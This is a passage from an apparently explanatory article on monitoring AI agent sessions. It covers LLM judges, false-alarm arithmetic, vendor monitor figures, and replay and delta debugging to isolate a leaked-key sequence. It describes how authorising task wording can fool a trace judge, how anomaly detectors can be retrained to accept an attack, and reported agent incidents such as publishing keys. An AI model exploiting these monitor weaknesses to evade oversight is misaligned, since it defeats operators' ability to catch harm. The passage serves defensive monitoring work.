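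Finally, some of the text in a trace is written by the agent itself or by third parties, and it may mislead the judge. Setia and colleagues had agents carry out identical harmful commands while varying the wording of the task. When the wording presented the actions as authorised, the trace judge caught 1 of 6 runs, down from 4 of 6, while the environment judge caught all six each time. With so few runs, the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.24). Asking the agent for more commentary on its work had no clear effect.

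Anthropic removes the agent's messages and the tool results before its judge sees the session. It leaves out the messages so that the agent can't persuade the judge to approve something, and the tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive there. Including them made the judge less accurate on Anthropic's tests. Without them, the judge often can't trace where a value came from. In the leaked-key session, this judge would still see the key in the arguments of write_file, but it would not see the key if the agent had copied the file with a shell command.

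## False alarms and how a suspected combination is confirmed

A flagged session may have been unusual, broken a rule or done harm. An analyst can confirm that it was unusual by comparing it with earlier sessions, and that it broke a rule by checking the trace against the rule. To confirm harm, the analyst has to find out what changed outside the trace, for example whether strangers can now read a private file.

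### Unusual, forbidden and harmful sessions

The rule in this table is the one for the office agent, which forbids email once the agent has read private data:

| Session | Unusual? | Breaks the rule? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up a public holiday for the first time | Yes | No | No |
| The agent saves a private summary, then emails a public one | The first time | Yes | No |
| The agent emails a confidential summary to an outside list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
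| The agent copies a configuration file and publishes the API key in it | Probably not | No | Yes |

Mined workflows and surprise scores find unusual sessions, and written rules find forbidden ones. A language-model judge assesses harm, usually from the trace alone. The leaked key is the hardest case for mined workflows, surprise scores and written rules, because copying settings and publishing code are everyday work and nobody had written a rule against doing both.

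Computer security has long distinguished anomaly detection, which treats whatever is unusual as suspect, from signature detection, which looks for behaviour already described as undesirable (Axelsson, 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*). Anomaly detectors can catch unknown attacks, which signatures miss, but an attacker can gradually train such a detector to treat the attack as normal. An agent could do the same by accident. If it publishes a key every week and the operator keeps retraining the detector on all recent sessions, the detector will come to treat publishing keys as normal.

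### Why rare harm produces mostly false alarms

Suppose an operator runs 18,000 sessions a day, and assume for illustration that one in 10,000 is harmful, or 1.8 a day on average. A detector with 95% recall catches about 1.7 of these. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 180 harmless sessions a day, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

In general, if p is the share of sessions that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

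precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

TraceAegis's best result for the hospital agent implies a false positive rate of 3.3%, if its test set was balanced between normal and abnormal traces. The operator would then get 594 false alarms a day. The table gives the precision at both rates, with recall still at 95%:

| Share of sessions that are harmful | Precision, 1% false positives | Precision, 3.3% false positives |
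|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 22.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 0.29% |

If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, a day's false alarms would take 30 hours at the lower false-alarm rate and 99 hours at the higher one. Even if the detector caught every harmful session, precision at the lower rate would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless sessions.

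Axelsson made this argument about Unix networks. In his example, a small site produces a million log records a day, and two intrusions affect ten records each. If a detector flags all 20 of those records but also wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are correct. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring a detector whose alarms are usually false. He had no experiments on security staff to support this, but studies of plant operators suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

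An operator's precision can therefore be much lower than published figures. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model judge on *StepShield*, a benchmark of coding-agent sessions, and measured 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate. They calculate a precision of about 60%, assuming that 8.1% of sessions are harmful. If one in 10,000 were harmful, the same judge would have a precision of 0.17%.

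The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per call or per session. Anthropic's two-stage judge for Claude Code blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls. If errors were independent, a harmless session with 50 judged calls would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors probably cluster in certain sessions, so the real figure may be lower, but it will still be well above 0.4%.

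A second stage usually removes enough false alarms to justify the additional harm it misses. gu-log (2026), a blog that relays Anthropic's results, reports that the first stage alone missed 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic data thefts, while the two stages together missed 5.7%. Adding the second stage also cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. If one call in 10,000 were a theft, it would raise precision, the share of flagged calls that are thefts, from about 0.12% to 2.3%.

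These rates may not hold for other work. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of the same product on 253 actions in tasks such as cleaning up branches and restarting services. The product missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the judge, but the judge still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones among the 160 actions it reviewed. The exact rates are uncertain because the page is a repost and another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking. Operators still have good reason to test a detector on their own sessions before relying on a vendor's figures.

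### Snowflake's figures

Snowflake, a cloud data company, published two accounts of detecting dangerous agent activity in October 2026. The figures are the company's own. In one, Snowflake reviewed 610 internal sessions that its detector had flagged:

| Result of review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
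| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore between 3.4% and 8.0%, depending on the unresolved cases. Most of the flagged work, such as defensive security reviews and permission checks, only looked dangerous. Some confirmed detections were attempts that other controls had blocked, so "confirmed" does not always mean harm occurred. Snowflake cautions that these figures do not measure production accuracy, because the detector selected the sessions. The company does not state how many sessions the detector examined, so readers cannot calculate a false positive rate from these figures.

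In the other account, Snowflake describes a detector with two stages. A small model screens every trajectory, and a stronger model examines the suspicious ones with added context, such as the user's role and the scope of the work. Snowflake gives three results:

- In about 6,000 sessions from staff who test security by attacking systems, the detector found risky activity by every user. It issued no alerts once it had taken their authorisation into account.
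- In about 12,000 trajectories from engineers, it flagged three people. One case was real: an agent had terminated a process for everyone using a shared cloud workspace. The other two were ordinary software development.
- In daily use on about 18,000 internal trajectories, it flags fewer than 0.2%, or at most 36 a day.

It is unclear whether the two accounts describe the same version of the detector. Both describe a screening step followed by closer assessment, and Snowflake plans to offer both through its Cortex AI Gateway, but it gives no version numbers. Their stated scopes differ. The detector behind the 610 sessions focuses on cyber misuse by users, and Snowflake says it is not a general detector of agents exceeding their task. The two-stage detector covers both problems. Multiplying 36 flags a day by a precision of 3.4% gives about one real case a day at Snowflake, but this estimate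 is valid only if the figures describe the same detector and the same kind of traffic.

Snowflake gives no recall for either detector. In the trial with engineers, three other models reviewed every trace, including those the detector had passed, but the company does not report what they found. An operator would learn more about recall by planting sessions known to be harmful and counting how many the detector catches than by looking at the flag rate or checking a random sample of unflagged sessions. The flag rate can be low because the detector misses harmful sessions, and if one session in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain none.

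### Recovering the data path and checking authorisation

Suppose a detector flags the leaked-key session, and the log also contains two harmless calls, one that lists the old project's folder and one that writes a README file. The full sequence is list folder, read_file, write_file, write README, git commit, git push. If the key might be public, its owner should revoke it immediately, before the investigation continues.

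The analyst then traces the key from read_file to write_file by matching text. For the commit, the log records only "12 files committed", so the analyst has to open it and look for the configuration file. Developers often configure Git to ignore such files, in which case the commit would not contain the key and the analyst can clear the session. If the file is there, the analyst checks whether the push succeeded and who can read the repository.

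The analyst next checks whether anyone authorised the result. The user asked the agent to copy the settings and publish the project, but did not mention the key in either request. The analyst can ask the user and the key's owner, who may explain that it belongs to a public demonstration account. The destination affects how serious the leak is. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log of agent incidents, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. The engineer had not intended that, but far fewer people could see the token than if the agent had published it.

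Finding the live key in a public repository proves the leak, but it does not show which calls were necessary or how likely the agent is to do it again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a person or model who only reads a finished transcript cannot tell what caused a failure from what happened alongside it. They recommend restoring the agent's situation at some point in the session, changing one thing and running the agent again from there.

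### Replaying the session in an isolated copy

The analyst rebuilds both project folders as they were before the first call, on a machine with no network access. A local repository stands in for GitHub, and a fake key in the same format replaces the real one. The analyst then tests for harm by checking whether the fake key appears in the local repository.

The analyst can replay the recorded calls exactly to test what they do, or let the model choose again from some point onwards to test what the agent tends to do. Both methods depend on restoring the original conditions, which is difficult.

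Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether a run restored from a saved state continues the same way as the original. They used a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random, with a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored states had the same digital fingerprints as the originals, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring that position removed every difference. Comparing the copies of a state with each other would not have exposed the problem, because they all agreed. Checking only the final task result would also have missed it, because the result was the same every time.

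Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed sessions from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, in containers with no network. Under the recorded settings, 42 sessions matched the original in printed output, database changes and task result. When they reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the extra mismatches under the recorded settings were harmless differences in the text of login tokens, and leaving printed output out of the comparison reduced the gap between the two settings from 26 sessions to 4. In another session, two replays passed all the checks, but a test program run afterwards added a playlist row to the database in only one of them, because the login tokens were related differently.

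For the leaked key, the analyst should therefore decide in advance that the contents of the committed files have to match. A replayed commit normally gets a new identifier because Git includes the time in the calculation, but this doesn't affect whether the key leaked.

### Removing calls one at a time

With a working replay, the analyst removes a call, runs the session again and searches the stand-in repository. If the key still appears, the removed call was unnecessary and can stay out. The expected results for the six calls follow from how the tools work:

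| Change | Does the fake key reach the stand-in repository? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Leave out the folder listing | Yes |
| Leave out the README | Yes |
| Leave out read_file and replay the rest as recorded | Yes |
| Make read_file return harmless settings and let the agent continue | No |
| Leave out write_file | No |
| Leave out the commit | No |
| Leave out the push | No |

The fourth row is misleading in the same way as the exact replay in the patent example. The recorded arguments of write_file already contain the key, so an analyst who relied on that row alone would wrongly drop read_file from the combination. Changing what read_file returns shows that it is necessary, because the agent then copies harmless settings instead of the key. The smallest harmful sequence is read, write, commit and push.

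Programmers have long used a faster version of this method, called delta debugging, to find the part of an input that makes a program fail. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes the algorithm Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced, which splits the input into parts, then tests each part alone and the input without that part. Whenever a smaller version still fails, the algorithm continues from there. It stops when removing any single element would make the failure disappear, a condition called 1-minimal. In an example from *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025), the algorithm has reduced a program of eight statements to the two responsible by its 26th test. Six tool calls don't need this, but testing large blocks first could save a lot of time in a session with hundreds of calls.

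A 1-minimal sequence is not always the shortest one that causes the harm. Suppose the agent had encrypted the configuration file and then decrypted it before the commit. Removing only the encryption would make the decryption fail, and removing only the decryption would leave the key unreadable, so both calls would seem necessary, even though the key would still leak if both were removed. The minimal unsafe sets of the capability model avoid this problem because removing a capability in that model never makes anything else possible.

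Classical delta debugging also assumes that an input either always fails or never does, while an agent may behave differently on each run. If an agent leaks the key in 60% of fresh runs, one clean run after the analyst changes something is weak evidence that the change stopped the leak, because 40% of runs would be clean without it. If the change had no effect, five clean runs in a row would happen only about 1% of the time.

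*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for the chance that a failed session succeeds when rerun without any change. It restores the session to a chosen step and has the same agent continue five times with one action replaced and five times with the original action. It then subtracts the second success rate from the first. The control is necessary because the agent succeeded in 27.7% of runs that were restarted at random steps with nothing changed.

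Several other methods reduce or repair agent sessions, but for other purposes. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) removes groups of an agent's code edits, then single edits, and tests the program after each removal. In one example, it cut a 21-line fix to the three lines that mattered. It needed roughly half as many tests as delta debugging, because the order of the agent's edits indicates which ones belong together. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest change that makes a failed task succeed, in areas such as mathematics and medical browsing. *DoVer* (2025) edits and reruns sessions automatically, and notes that the existing manual tools for this are hard to scale.

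None of these projects shortens a harmful sequence of individually acceptable tool calls. The idea that the procedure would work for this is inferred from software debugging, and it is unknown how much effort it takes or how reliable it is on real incidents.

It can be hard to say how much each call in a harmful combination contributed. If harm requires two bad decisions, correcting either one prevents it, so each seems fully responsible and the shares add up to 200%. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a step's effect over every combination of the other steps. In a synthetic test with three steps, two of which were necessary for harm, the method gave those two 0.44 and 0.45 and the third about zero, close to the correct total of 0.91. Shah validated it only on synthetic models and excludes real tools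 with side effects. An analyst deciding what to block may not need the shares, since blocking any necessary call prevents the harm.

### Searching old traces

Once the analyst has found the smallest sequence, they can search for it in earlier sessions, which may contain it too. Searching for the four tool names alone would return every session in which an agent published a project normally, so the query has to look for a file that contains something resembling a secret and was copied into a folder that the agent later committed and pushed. The query should allow other calls in between and include copies made with shell commands. If the logs contain no arguments or results, the analyst can search the published repositories for keys instead.

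The search tool that Manglik and colleagues built to diagnose failed tasks similarly labels each hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive, and cites the traces it counted. In a security search, each match would still need its own check of the data path and authorisation.

An operator can also use the search to test a new rule before turning it on. With 90 days of logs, the operator in the earlier example could run the rule on 1.62 million past sessions and count the false alarms.

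### Before the action or after the session

The timing of an alarm determines what the operator can still prevent. For the leaked key:

| Time of the alarm | What the operator can do |
|---|---|
| Before write_file | Remove the key from the copied settings |
| Before the commit | Leave the file out |
| Before the push | Rewrite the commit, so that nothing becomes public |
| Just after the push | Revoke the key and check whether anyone used it |
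| Weeks later | Revoke the key, investigate past use and prevent a repeat |

A leaked key is easier to remedy than most leaked secrets because its owner can revoke it. A medical record can't be made private again once a stranger has read it, and the deleted patent application can be recovered only if there is a backup. Detection before the action matters most for harms like these. A review after the session can still find other victims, supply a new rule and stop the next incident.

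Felicia and colleagues marked the step in each harmful StepShield session where the agent first departed from its task. For the sessions each detector caught, they measured how often its first alarm came at that step or within the next three. The judge's first alarm fell in that window in 89% of the sessions it caught. A set of 847 text patterns caught 86% of harmful sessions, but its first alarm fell in the window in only 23% of those, no better than choosing a step at random (24%). On average, the patterns triggered five steps too early, on harmless code, and they flagged 78% of the clean sessions.

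An alarm that counts as early in this test can still come too late, because an agent can publish a key in a single step. The test also requires each session to have one step where the agent goes wrong. Language models wrote the test sessions to include such a step, but the leaked-key session has no obvious one, because reading the file was part of the job and the danger grew with each later call.

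Investigating failures and preventing them may also be different skills. Canale and Soulis tested four models in both roles on the same 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop. As investigators, the models saw the whole run and knew that it had failed. As live supervisors, they saw each irreversible action before it happened, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the agent's success rate by 45.2 percentage points when it investigated afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised live. As a supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models showed no significant difference between the roles. The study covered only unintentional mistakes in one simulated business, so it doesn't establish a general rule about models, but it is a reason to test a monitor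 in the role it will have.

False alarms are also easier to tolerate when the monitor raises them before the action instead of after the session. A security team reviewing finished sessions would have to check all 180 false alarms a day. A live monitor spreads them across many users, each of whom probably knows whether the action was intended. This makes a 1% false positive rate more tolerable, provided that each user gets few enough warnings to read them. Asking the user does not work when the user is the attacker, or when the user approves a push without knowing what is in the file, as with the leaked key.
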